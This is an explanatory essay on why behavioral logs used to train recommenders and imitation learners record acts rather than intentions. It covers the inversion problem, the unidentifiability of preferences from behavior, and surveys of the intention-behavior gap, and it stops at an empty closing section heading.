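# Training data that records what people did rather than what they meant to do

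## What a behavioral log records and what models learn from it

Recommender systems are programs that choose which posts, videos or products to show a person. Most learn from a behavioral log, a stored record of what people did on a system, such as clicks, purchases and minutes watched. Imitation learning, which trains a model to act as people did in recorded examples, relies on similar records, such as mouse movements or a robot operator's steering. But people often act against their own plans. They open an app out of habit, press the wrong button, or stay up for one more video, and the log stores these acts in the same format as the ones they intended. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied whether a model can tell the two apart, and what other data it would need to do so.

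### From an act to a training label

A label is the answer a model should learn to give for one training example. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes how LinkedIn produces labels for the model that orders most of its feed. Each example is one showing of a post to a member. LinkedIn keeps the showings that led to a click and a random sample of about a tenth of the rest. Separate labels record whether the member liked, commented on or shared the post, or stayed on it beyond a set time ("long dwell"), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model takes in up to 1,000 posts from the member's recent history, with the member's actions on each, and predicts the probability of each action on a new post. LinkedIn then ranks posts by a weighted sum of these probabilities.

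During training, the model pays a penalty for each prediction:

penalty = −[a · log p + (1 − a) · log(1 − p)]

Here a is the label and p is the predicted probability. If members in a given situation take the action in a fraction f of the training examples, the average penalty is lowest when p equals f. A well-trained model therefore outputs how often members in that situation took the action in its training data. The formula has no term for whether the member was glad to have taken it.

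Platforms differ in which actions they count. The ranking model of X, formerly Twitter, predicts fifteen, including blocks, mutes and reports, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. *Accelerating Generative Recommendation via Simple Categorical User Sequence Compression* (2026) describes the general task as estimating the probability of a user's next item and next action given the sequence so far. Any such logged action is usually called engagement. Reading engagement as liking requires the assumption that what people choose shows what they prefer, which economists call revealed preference. Stated preference is what people say they want when asked. LinkedIn's evaluation also relies on this assumption about choices, since it measures success by the same kinds of behavior that the labels count. Hertel and colleagues report that their model raised time spent by 2.10% and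 likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%.

Imitation learning makes labels in much the same way. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,625 tasks that people had carried out on their own computers. They used these to teach a model to operate a computer. Their software recorded the screen, the mouse and the keyboard. It merged thousands of tiny signals into a short list of actions, such as a click or a typed phrase, and paired each action with the screen as it looked just before. The model learns to predict the recorded action from the task instruction and everything up to that point.

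Annotators submit a description of the overall goal with each recording. A language model then checks every step for errors and redundancy, and training skips the steps that fail. A stray click can count as an error because the annotator has stated the goal, which a feed's log doesn't record.

Ordinary work seldom comes with such a note. In April 2026 Meta told US employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, quotes a spokesperson saying that the models need "real examples" of how people use computers. Staff could help just by doing their daily work, so the record could have included menus they opened by mistake along with the right ones. Meta later suspended the program after an engineer discovered that the data were accessible across the company.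 Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported in September that Meta had not said whether it trained any model on the data.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from recorded behavior. This function gives situations and actions numerical scores that would explain why the person acted that way. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this method assumes people act rationally in pursuit of the reward, while imitation learning does not.

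### Intentions, lapses and regret

An intention is what a person has decided or planned to do. *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a review of the psychological research, defines behavioral intentions as self-instructions to perform particular actions, such as spending Monday morning working on a paper. A researcher can ask about an intention before, during or after the act, and the answers may differ, so the timing of the question matters in every study of intentions.

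A lapse is an act that goes against the person's own intention or considered judgment, whatever the cause. Philosophers have mostly discussed one cause, akrasia, which is acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgment of which option is better overall, while aware of that judgment. This is the standard case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, though Plato's Socrates denied that anyone could act this way. Many lapses in a log, such as slips of the thumb, are less puzzling and don't involve akrasia.

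*Weakness of will as intention-violation* examines Richard Holton's rival account of weak will, in which the central cases are failures to act on one's intentions rather than acts against one's better judgment. Holton adds that dropping an intention is weakness only when the person should have kept it. This condition matters when comparing plans with behavior. A user who planned to watch a documentary but came home with a headache and put on a cartoon has changed plans for a good reason, yet a study that checks only whether the act matched the plan will count this as a lapse.

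Regret, a person's later judgment that another choice would have been better, is evidence of a lapse but not the same as one, because people also regret careful choices that turned out badly and soon forget many careless ones. Machine-learning papers also use "regret" for how much worse a policy (a rule for choosing actions) does than the best possible one. "Shortfall" is a less confusing name for that quantity.

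An imitation learner copies lapses along with everything else in the demonstrations, while inverse reinforcement learning, in its basic form, treats lapses as something the person wanted. Its founding paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), posed the problem for "observed, optimal behavior", which by definition contains no lapses.

### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2023) named the general difficulty in *The Inversion Problem*. An inversion problem arises when the goal concerns a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered opinion, that the behavioral data do not measure directly. Inferring the state from the behavior requires a theory of how the state produces the behavior. They compare this to sonar, where a submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to come back. To turn those times into distances,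 the crew needs the physics of sound in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. It is easier to mistake clicks for a direct record of what people like than to mistake echo times for a picture of the sea floor.

Their main example is a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks to match. It never runs out of milk, and it sometimes orders a new food that the owner turns out to enjoy. But the owner cannot resist Doritos, and has coped so far by buying only a few small bags. Because the owner always finishes the Doritos, the pantry orders larger bags, and then more of them, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. The authors stipulate that the manufacturer has no motive to overfeed anyone, since it wants a customer who stays happy and buys another pantry. The pantry can predict very well what the owner will eat and still fail them, because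 that is not quite what they wanted it to learn.

The other example concerns expertise. Developers who want to automate the reading of X-rays usually train a model on radiologists' diagnoses, since a physical ground truth is rarely available. They want the radiologist's expert judgment, but they have only what the radiologist said about that X-ray at that hour. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. As far as they know, developers typically don't even collect the number of hours the radiologist had worked, which a model would need in order to adjust for fatigue.

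The argument is conceptual. The pantry is fictional, and the authors concede that they have direct evidence of real-world consequences for social media but not for automated experts. They also suggest that inversion problems may be more common than pure prediction problems, because they found examples of the former easily and struggled to find the latter. That is weak evidence about frequency, and surveys and diaries are needed to measure how often people lapse. The authors also define "preferences" as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, which they doubt anyone can ever measure exactly.

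### Ten evenings with a video app

A few lapses can do a lot of damage. Suppose a user opens a video app on ten evenings, picking a short clip on seven and a documentary on three. On four of the clip evenings, the user had meant to watch the documentary.

| | Picked the clip | Picked the documentary | Evenings meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant to watch the clip | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Meant to watch the documentary | 4 | 3 | 7 |
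| Evenings picked | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The log holds only the bottom row, and a model that fits it ranks clips first, 7 to 3. The right-hand column shows the intentions, where documentaries lead 7 to 3. Three lapses were enough to reverse the order; two would have produced a 5–5 tie.

Suppose the app now collects a thousand evenings instead of ten, and the user still lapses on four of every seven evenings meant for a documentary. The log will show about 700 clips and 300 documentaries. The statistical uncertainty around the documentary's 30% share falls from roughly 14 percentage points to 1.4, but the estimate remains far below the 70% of evenings on which the user meant to watch one.

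Random slips shrink the preferred option's lead without reversing it. Imagine that the user never gives in to temptation but has a one-in-five chance of hitting the wrong tile on any evening. Out of 100 evenings, the user means to watch the documentary on 70 and clips on 30. Slips turn 14 of the documentary evenings into clips and 6 of the clip evenings into documentaries, which leaves 62 documentaries. Every extra evening makes the true order more certain. The log is misleading in the first case because all the lapses are in the same direction, and adding more users does not help if their lapses are in that direction too.

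Kleinberg and colleagues use a real example from baseball, where the right answer is known. The rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but the zone umpires call is shorter and wider, closer to an irregular oval. A robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the oval, and more pitches would only make it learn the oval more precisely. The case of the tired radiologist is less clear, because a 25% rise in errors could be random or systematic. If fatigue just makes readings erratic, a model trained on thousands of them may lose little accuracy. If it makes radiologists miss the same faint signs every time, the model will learn to miss them too.

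A second user who meant to watch all seven clips would also leave the same record. Inverse reinforcement learning faces a general version of this problem because several reward functions can fit the same behavior. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed for this reason.

The difference between what users did and what they intended doesn't matter to an engineer reserving server capacity for the evening. The servers will have to deliver seven clips and three documentaries whatever the user intended, and an engineer who planned for the intentions would have the wrong files ready. The log is enough to forecast load, but a service that tries to help the user spend evenings as planned needs the intentions in the right-hand column. Recommenders can belong to either group, depending on their goal. Kleinberg and colleagues grant that a company whose only goal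 is engagement has no inversion problem.

### Causes of lapses and the traces they leave

More data of a different kind may help, and which kind depends on why the person lapsed.

The pantry owner struggles with impulse. Economists describe much of impulse as present bias, extra weight on immediate rewards that makes a choice made on the spot differ from one made in advance. Kleinberg and colleagues give the textbook example: a person prefers $5 today to $10 tomorrow, but prefers $10 next Sunday to $5 next Saturday. Impulse therefore shows up when the same person chooses both in advance and on the spot. It can also show up in commitment devices, restrictions people place on their own future choices, like the rule about small bags.

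Habit is behavior that a familiar cue triggers without a fresh decision. Such automatic responses usually serve people well and are sometimes better than deliberate ones. When a habit works against someone, it can appear in a log as a gap between quick acts and slow ones. Clicking on an article may be nearly automatic, while reading it to the end or commenting on it takes more thought. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking for content on which these measures diverge, but caution that the slower measure is only less prone to bias, and that simply giving it more weight would not remove the bias.

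Even without temptation, people may choose a worse option by mistake or because they don't know about a better one. People click search results near the top of a page even when a better answer sits lower down, an effect called position bias. In the log, this appears as clicks that follow the order of the list, and researchers who measured the bias with eye-tracking were able to improve search rankings. The log may also show that someone quickly left an item that disappointed them. Ignorance of a better option is much harder to detect, because the log has no entry for an option that never appeared on the screen.

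Behavior can drift gradually within a session, so that later acts differ from earlier ones, as when someone who planned to spend ten minutes stays for an hour or a radiologist tires. A log can show this only if it records the time since the session began. In LinkedIn's data, when a member spends more than 15 seconds on the first post, long stays on later posts in that session become more likely. This may reflect drift, or the member may simply have had more time that day. Hertel and colleagues treated the pattern as a problem because their model was exploiting labels in training that it would not have when serving live users. Shuffling the order of posts within each session fixed this, but it also removed the sequence needed to detect drift.

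A misleading interface can produce lapses in people who are neither tempted nor tired. Such an interface is called a dark pattern when its design steers people into a choice they would not otherwise make, such as by placing a bright "accept" button beside a faint "decline". In a log, these lapses vary more with the page design than with the person, so many different users make the same unwanted choice on one version of a page and stop making it on another. If a company has only ever shown one version, its log can't provide this comparison, and the unwanted choices will look like a popular preference.

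## Why behavior alone cannot separate a lapse from a preference

Each of these traces is evidence of a lapse only if we already assume something about how people go wrong. For instance, if people act differently when they act quickly than when they act slowly, this suggests a bad habit only if the slow acts are a better guide to what they prefer, and the log can't establish that. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete record of behavior does not remove the need for such an assumption.

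A person might open a video app at 11 p.m. every night and watch for an hour. That hour may be their favorite part of the day, or they may mean to go to sleep at eleven and fail every time.

### Splitting behavior into goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person as a pair. One half is a reward function R, whose scores here run from −1 to 1. The other half is a planner p, the rule that turns those scores into actions, with all the person's biases included. Together they produce the person's policy π, a complete account of what the person does in each situation:

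p(R) = π

They then assume that the observer already knows the entire policy, which makes the observer's task as easy as possible. The observer can predict what the person will do at 11 p.m. on any night, including future nights, and only has to work out which planner and which reward function produced the behavior.

Behavior alone cannot separate a lapse from a preference, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that outputs the observed policy π whatever reward function it receives. Every such pair fits the behavior perfectly. For example, a person who loathes videos fits the 11 p.m. record if their planner has them open the app regardless of what they like.

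Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the person's ranking of options unchanged, so not knowing the scale is harmless. An observer who has seen an ideally rational person in only a few situations can learn more by watching them in others. Neither point helps here, because the policy already covers every situation and the person may not be rational.

The table gives five pairs that fit the 11 p.m. habit. Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate, and anyone can build them mechanically from any policy.

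| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Video at 11 p.m. is worth more than sleep | Picks the best option |
| Lapse | Sleep is worth more than video at 11 p.m. | Picks the best option by day but gives in to impulse at night |
| Indifferent | Everything is worth 0 | Opens the app at 11 p.m. whatever the rewards are |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
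| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Under the greedy pair, the person never makes a mistake and wanted every stray tap and every late night. Anyone who reads engagement as liking comes close to this view. Under the anti-greedy pair, everything the person does is a mistake. Under the indifferent pair, the person has no preferences, so nothing they do can be a mistake. Nobody would seriously describe a friend in either of these last two ways, but both predict the behavior exactly as well as the two ordinary explanations do.

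### The cost of guessing wrong

Suppose the phone can either suggest a video or dim the screen at 11 p.m., and the person goes along with whichever it does. If the outcome the person wants is worth 1 and the other is worth −1, a wrong guess falls short of the best outcome by 2, the largest shortfall possible on one night. If the phone suggests a video with probability q, the expected shortfall is 2q when the person really wants sleep and 2(1 − q) when the person really wants the video. At least one of these is 1 or more for any q, so the phone can't reduce its worst-case expected shortfall below half of the maximum, and it reaches half only by choosing the two actions with equal probability.

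Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version, which also covers long sequences of decisions, from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. For any policy a helper follows, some reward function exists under which

shortfall of that policy ≥ ½ × (largest shortfall of any policy under any reward function)

The bound describes a worst case that includes reward functions no sensible person would consider. An observer who is 90% sure that the person wants sleep can dim the screen and expect a shortfall of only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. But the observer can't reach that 90% from behavior alone, because calculating how strongly the behavior supports a given reward function requires first assigning a probability to each planner, and those probabilities can't be derived from the behavior.

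### Why simpler explanations do not win

Scientists routinely face a similar problem, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and they choose a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs, even though they look contrived.

Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Suppose the shortest program for the person's whole policy is 10,000 bits long, and an instruction to apply a planner to a reward function takes 50 bits. No compatible pair can then be shorter than 9,950 bits, because adding the 50-bit instruction to a shorter pair would produce the policy in under 10,000 bits. The indifferent pair needs the program for the policy plus a short wrapper meaning "ignore the reward", which might take another 50 bits. Its total is 10,050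 bits, within 100 of the lowest possible figure. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs also need only the program for the policy and a few extra lines.

Choosing the simplest explanation can't settle the direction of a preference either. In the lapse explanation, the person values sleep. A second explanation reverses every reward, so that the person hates sleep, and changes the planner so that it reverses the rewards it receives before using them. The two reversals cancel, so both explanations predict the same behavior, and the second is barely longer than the first.

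Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair, the one that matches human judgments about when people are irrational, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible planner would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it would have to account for why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, across cultures and sometimes with themselves. And nobody has found a simple recipe for inferring goals from behavior, despite a very long search. These reasons make the conjecture plausible, though the last is weak because people can also fail to find a recipe that is simple.

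The conjecture could well be false. The shortest program for someone's behavior might compute it from that person's real goals and weaknesses, in which case the sensible pair would be about as short as the policy. Simplicity would still only produce a tie, because the degenerate pairs contain the same program for the policy and would become shorter by the same amount.

A more serious gap is the choice of computer language. Switching languages changes all program lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. If a language used the single symbol "0" for the sensible pair and needed millions of bits for every rival, choosing the simplest pair would give the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations they rely on, such as ignoring an input or flipping a sign, add only a small number of bits.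 They leave that number to intuition, and there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language.

This limits the theorem but is unlikely to help in practice. These operations take only a line or two in ordinary programming languages, and to design a language that favored the sensible pair, an engineer would already need to know how to recognize it.

Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three, but a mixture that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others can still meet this requirement.

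### Adding a morning lock

The natural response is to look at more of the person's life. Suppose the person sets a lock on the video app each morning for that night, then enters the code at 11 p.m. and removes it. The lock is a commitment device, and economists have measured the demand for such limits. Most people would conclude from this pattern that the late nights are lapses.

A person who always ranked video above sleep, cared only about those two outcomes and reliably picked the best option would have no reason to set the lock. Setting it therefore suggests that the morning and night choices conflict, but doesn't show which one is mistaken. The person may know at breakfast what is good for them and give in at night. Or they may have read too many articles about sleep, feel obliged to set the lock every morning, and sensibly ignore it once the day's work is over. The degenerate pairs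 also fit this behavior easily. The greedy one adds a reward of 1 for setting the lock and another for removing it.

In the formal argument, the lock is part of the policy, which the observer already knew in full. To favor the "lapse" reading, the observer has to add a rule such as "when two choices conflict, the one made calmly and in advance counts for more". Under that rule the person prefers sleep, but the same record shows a preference for video if the observer instead gives more weight to choices made when the reward is immediate.

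Armstrong and Mindermann call such rules normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward function that no observation of behavior can establish. They compare their result to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

People judge each other's lapses every day and often agree, even though behavior alone cannot separate a lapse from a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this agreement by the normative assumptions people share. Because of these assumptions, a friend who hears about the lock doesn't seriously consider that the person might hate sleep. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions of this kind would let a machine infer the rest from data, and some algorithms do adopt one and then estimate a person's biases. A shared assumption may be a good one, but it still has to come from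 outside the log, and people who don't share it will get different answers from the same data.

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who plays as if he has an unbeatable hand, although the odds are against it. Alice bets that she can win. She may want the money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be judging it by his confidence. The two goals are exact opposites in that hand, but they lead to the same bet. Looking inside Alice might help to tell them apart. If she were a computer program, reading her code could settle the matter, provided that the variable labeled "cards" actually stood for the cards. With a human, the observer would have to make the same kind of assumption about what a pause or a brain signal means.

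### When the bias is known

Knowing the planner helps the observer, but it may not be enough. Suppose the person's only weakness is present bias, and the observer knows its exact form. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that the observer still generally cannot infer the rewards well enough to calculate what the person would do without the bias.

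Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Exponential discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a fixed number no greater than 1. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies it by 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. Behavioral research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better, but only exponential discounting guarantees that a preference between two plans never reverses just because time has passed.

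Skalse and Abate illustrate a reversal with the example of a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and the benefits afterward 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home, worth 0. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

When preferences reverse like this, a resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership expecting to use it, then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy the membership. The 11 p.m. person fits none of these types neatly, because a naive person would see no need for a lock and a sophisticated one wouldn't bother with a lock they expected to remove.

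Skalse and Abate's result can be illustrated with two people who discount as in the gym example, counting tomorrow half as much as today. For Ana, the video is worth 3 tonight and a good night's sleep is worth 4 tomorrow, so at 11 p.m. she values the video more by 3 − 4/2 = 1. For Ben, the video is worth 1 and the sleep is worth nothing, so he also values the video more by 1. In the model, the odds of choosing each option depend only on this difference, so Ana and Ben are equally likely to choose the video at 11 p.m., and no number of observations of that choice can tell them apart. But if tomorrow counted in full, Ana should go to sleep and Ben should watch the video.

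In almost every environment, an observer cannot tell from behavior alone what a person would do under a different kind of discounting. Skalse and Abate prove that for any reward function, there is a second one that produces the same behavior under the person's actual discounting but different behavior under the new kind. The proof requires only that the person's actions affect where they end up, and that the two kinds of discounting already differ after one step.

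Even if Ana sets the morning lock and Ben, who has no reason to protect his sleep, does not, their behavior remains ambiguous because people may care about the lock itself. Suppose setting the lock makes someone feel virtuous in the morning, a benefit of 1, and having a locked phone is a nuisance at night, a loss of 2, whatever they then do. If they give the night half as much weight as the morning when deciding whether to set the lock, the benefit and the loss cancel. At night, the nuisance applies equally to both options, so it doesn't affect that choice either. The person behaves as if neither the benefit nor the loss existed, yet someone who gave morning and night equal weight would count a net loss of 1. To rule this out, the observer must assume that the person cares only about the video and the sleep, not the lock itself.

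The theorems apply to a simplified world with a finite number of situations and actions, where every sequence of decisions ends within a fixed number of steps. People choose better options more often than worse ones, according to a standard formula called Boltzmann rationality. The observer has unlimited data and knows the environment, the discounting and the amount of randomness, so a real company would be worse off in those respects. However, each theorem concerns behavior in one fixed environment, and watching the same person in several might narrow the possibilities. Skalse and Abate also do not show that the rival reward function is believable. An observer who knows that hardly anyone places no value on sleep can dismiss Ben's rewards, but that knowledge is about people in general and has to come from outside the log.

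### Whether there is a true preference to find

Both proofs take for granted that the person has a reward function. Economists and philosophers dispute even that.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) tried to do without hidden preferences. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation, such as the time of choosing or the order of a menu, that may affect a choice but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf. They count one option as clearly better for a person than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If the person's choices between two options conflict, the method doesn't rank them.

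For the 11 p.m. person, the time of choosing is an ancillary condition. The person chooses sleep in the morning and video at night, so neither is clearly better. An analyst who wants an answer has to discard the choices made in unsuitable conditions. One can argue for discarding the night choice because it happens under temptation, or the morning choice because people over-intellectualize pleasures from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel describe both arguments and conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". Armstrong and Mindermann reached the same conclusion by a different argument.

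Analysts can discard choices on principled grounds, for example when the conditions stop someone from paying attention, processing information or carrying out a desired course of action. This works well for a confusing page or a hidden button but less well for temptation, because whether a choice made at 11 p.m. frustrates a desired course of action depends on what the person desired, which is what the analyst was trying to find out.

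Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that trying to uncover people's true preferences by removing their errors is misguided. In their view, it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons, or shown that it exists.

They make the point with a man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is an imagined person with Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. If Joe has a true preference, SuperReasoner ought to reveal it. But SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how pleasant the cake will be, and may still find that nothing determines how to weigh health against pleasure. He feels the same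 pull toward the more prominent item as Joe does, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. In that case Joe's choices vary with the display even though he has made no error, and he has no hidden preference to recover.

Infante and colleagues accept that when energy companies sell an identical product at different prices, a customer who pays more than necessary has probably made a mistake. Tapping the wrong tile seems to be the same kind of mistake. The objection applies to cases like the 11 p.m. video, in which someone has to weigh two things that both matter.

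Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, agrees with much of this but defends Bernheim and Rangel. She argues that the idea of a true preference faces a dilemma. If it is an actual mental state, then every inconsistent choice must be a case of weak will, which is implausible. If it is what the person would want under ideal conditions, it may have little to do with what they want now. A person who knew everything might have no desire to read, but we can't infer from this whether reading is good for someone who knows less.

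She responds by no longer treating preferences between options as basic. People have more fundamental concerns and work out their preferences from these when they need to choose, so a preference is mistaken if they made an error in working it out. She draws on *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016), which separates judgments about ends from judgments about the means to them. Her account doesn't require an inner agent, and where a person's concerns don't settle which option they prefer, Bernheim and Rangel's method can leave the question open.

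This distinction divides the 11 p.m. cases. Someone who opens the app expecting to watch for ten minutes, and always stays for an hour, is wrong about a means. An observer could discover this by asking how long they expect to stay, without judging whether sleep matters more than fun. Someone who knows it will be an hour, knows how tired they will feel tomorrow and watches anyway may have made no mistake of this kind. The dispute continues. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answered the criticisms, but Sugden still maintains that most work in the field relies on an inner rational agent.

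### The morning before, the moment and the morning after

Even if the person is the final authority on what is good for them, the person's opinion changes with the hour.

One reason to favor the choice made the morning before is that the person makes it out of reach of the temptation. But someone who chooses early may still not be calm. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to pick a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Supporters of advance choices can reply that we should pick calm moments more carefully, by asking people after lunch.

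At 11 p.m. the person knows things that nobody could have known at breakfast, such as how awful the day was, and can feel the pleasure at stake. A person may also reasonably want some spontaneity rather than live by resolutions all the time. The best reply is that the person gets the enjoyment at 11 p.m. and leaves the tiredness for the morning, when it is too late to change the decision.

In defending true preferences, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that if Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can infer, without imagining any inner agent, that he prefers fruit to cake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, replied that regret depends on the situation too. Joe regrets the cake when he is standing in front of a mirror and isn't hungry. Had he reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted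 having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which of these moments reflects his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on when he is asked.

Regret can still be evidence of a lapse, because judgments made in different situations can agree. If the 11 p.m. person regrets the late nights when tired on Monday, when rested on Saturday and when reaching for the phone the next evening, a passing mood is a poor explanation. Bernheim and Rangel set a similar requirement for choices, that they all agree. Asking repeatedly at different times might provide this kind of evidence, which a single question at breakfast can't.

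Where the judgments don't agree, Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest way to use cleaned-up preferences. An economist who maps unemployment has to give every job seeker one home address, although some have two and others have none. The economist picks one by a more or less arbitrary rule and doesn't claim to know where the person really lives. A company could likewise adopt the rule that morning choices count in its app, and tell users so. But it would then have to give up the claim that the 11 p.m. video was a mistake, which was its reason for overruling the choice to watch it.

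## How often people act against their intentions, from surveys and diaries

Psychologists have usually asked people what they intend to do and later checked whether they did it, without trying to determine their true preferences. Most of this research is about health, because plans such as exercising three times a week are easy to state and fairly easy to check. More recent studies ask the questions on people's phones and link the answers to single sessions, which makes their data much more like the logs that recommender systems learn from.

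### Plans checked weeks later

About half of the people who say they intend to do something don't do it. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)* (Liao, Cowling and colleagues, 2011) cites an estimate of 47% by the psychologist Paschal Sheeran. *Beyond the cross-section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that 46% of people who intended to exercise didn't.

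That calculation leaves out people who acted without intending to. They matter most for a recommender, because a skipped run leaves no entry in a log, whereas an unplanned hour of videos leaves dozens. The two kinds of failure may also differ in how common they are. Liao and colleagues mention a study of seasonal flu vaccination in which only about half of those who intended to get the vaccine did so, but almost everyone who didn't intend to get it went without. Getting vaccinated takes a deliberate trip to a clinic, but opening an app takes one tap, so we can't assume the 47% figure applies to phone use.

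Other researchers report a correlation, which is 0 when intentions give no clue to behavior and 1 when behavior rises in exact step with them. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, combined 92 studies of exercise with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of r = 0.41. To get a sense of its size, pick two participants at random and bet that the one with the stronger intention exercises more. If intentions and exercise follow a joint bell curve, the chance of winning is

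½ + arcsin(0.41)/π ≈ 0.63

Differences in intention account for 17% of the variation in exercise (r² = 0.17). *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) reports similar shares, 18 to 23%, from reviews that cover many kinds of behavior.

The correlation doesn't measure how often people lapse, so the other 80% or so is not a lapse rate. Suppose three people plan to exercise two, four and six times a week, and manage one, two and three. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though each person did only half of what they planned.

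Even a correlation of 0.41 probably overstates how much intentions affect behavior. People who already run every Tuesday tend to say they intend to run, so part of the correlation comes from the routine. Experiments avoid this problem by changing some people's intentions and comparing their behavior with everyone else's. Webb and Sheeran reviewed 47 such experiments and found, according to Liao and colleagues' summary, that a medium-to-large change in intention caused only a small-to-medium change in behavior. In exercise programs that Yang and colleagues cite, intentions rose by 0.45 standard deviations and exercise by 0.15.

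Most of these studies also rely on self-reported behavior. Conner and Norman cite a review in which intentions, together with people's sense of control over the activity, explained 26% of the variation in self-reported physical activity but only 12% of the variation in objectively measured activity. One explanation is that people remember doing roughly what they had planned. A behavioral log records the act accurately but leaves out the plan.

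Some people who don't follow through have changed their minds. In January 2010, Liao and colleagues asked adults in Hong Kong whether they would get the swine flu vaccine, shortly before it became available to the general public. Of the 896 who also answered a second survey two months later, 67 had said they were likely or certain to get it. Only 7 of the 896 reported having had it. Even if all 7 were among the 67, about 90% of the people who intended to get vaccinated had not done so. But the epidemic had died down by the previous November, and around the time of the first survey local media were linking the vaccine to a case of paralysis and the death of an unborn child, links that health agencies disputed. People who avoided the vaccine mostly said that their risk of swine flu was low or that they worried about side effects. By Holton's standard, those who dropped the plan for good reasons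 were not weak-willed.

Changes of mind seem to explain much of the gap between what people intend and what they do. Across seven studies of physical activity that Conner and Norman describe, intentions correlated with behavior at 0.60 among people whose intentions had stayed stable and at 0.27 among the rest.

### One person over many days

A lapse happens within one person, but most of this research compares different people, which Jekauc and colleagues consider a basic error. Suppose one person runs about five times a week, a neighbor runs about once, and each usually intends to run about that often. A survey will show that people with stronger intentions run more. But the first person might run no more often in weeks with ambitious plans than in weeks with modest ones, and surveying each person once can't reveal this.

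Findings about a group apply to its individual members only if the process is ergodic, meaning roughly that the statistics of many people at one moment match those of one person over time. Jekauc and colleagues argue that psychological processes rarely meet this condition. They cite research in which day-to-day changes within the same people accounted for about half of the variation in intentions to exercise and more than three quarters of the variation in daily activity.

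Researchers also often measure something other than the exact intention they asked about. They may ask whether someone intends to exercise regularly over the next six months, then count the minutes of exercise in a single week. Jekauc and colleagues would instead ask people each weekday whether they plan to go to that Friday's fitness class, then record who attends.

Mismatched questions weaken the correlation and make the gap look larger than it is, while comparing people with settled routines can make it look smaller. Jekauc and colleagues offer no corrected figure, so "about half" is a rough estimate, and it applies to deliberate plans about health.

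### Questions in the middle of a phone session

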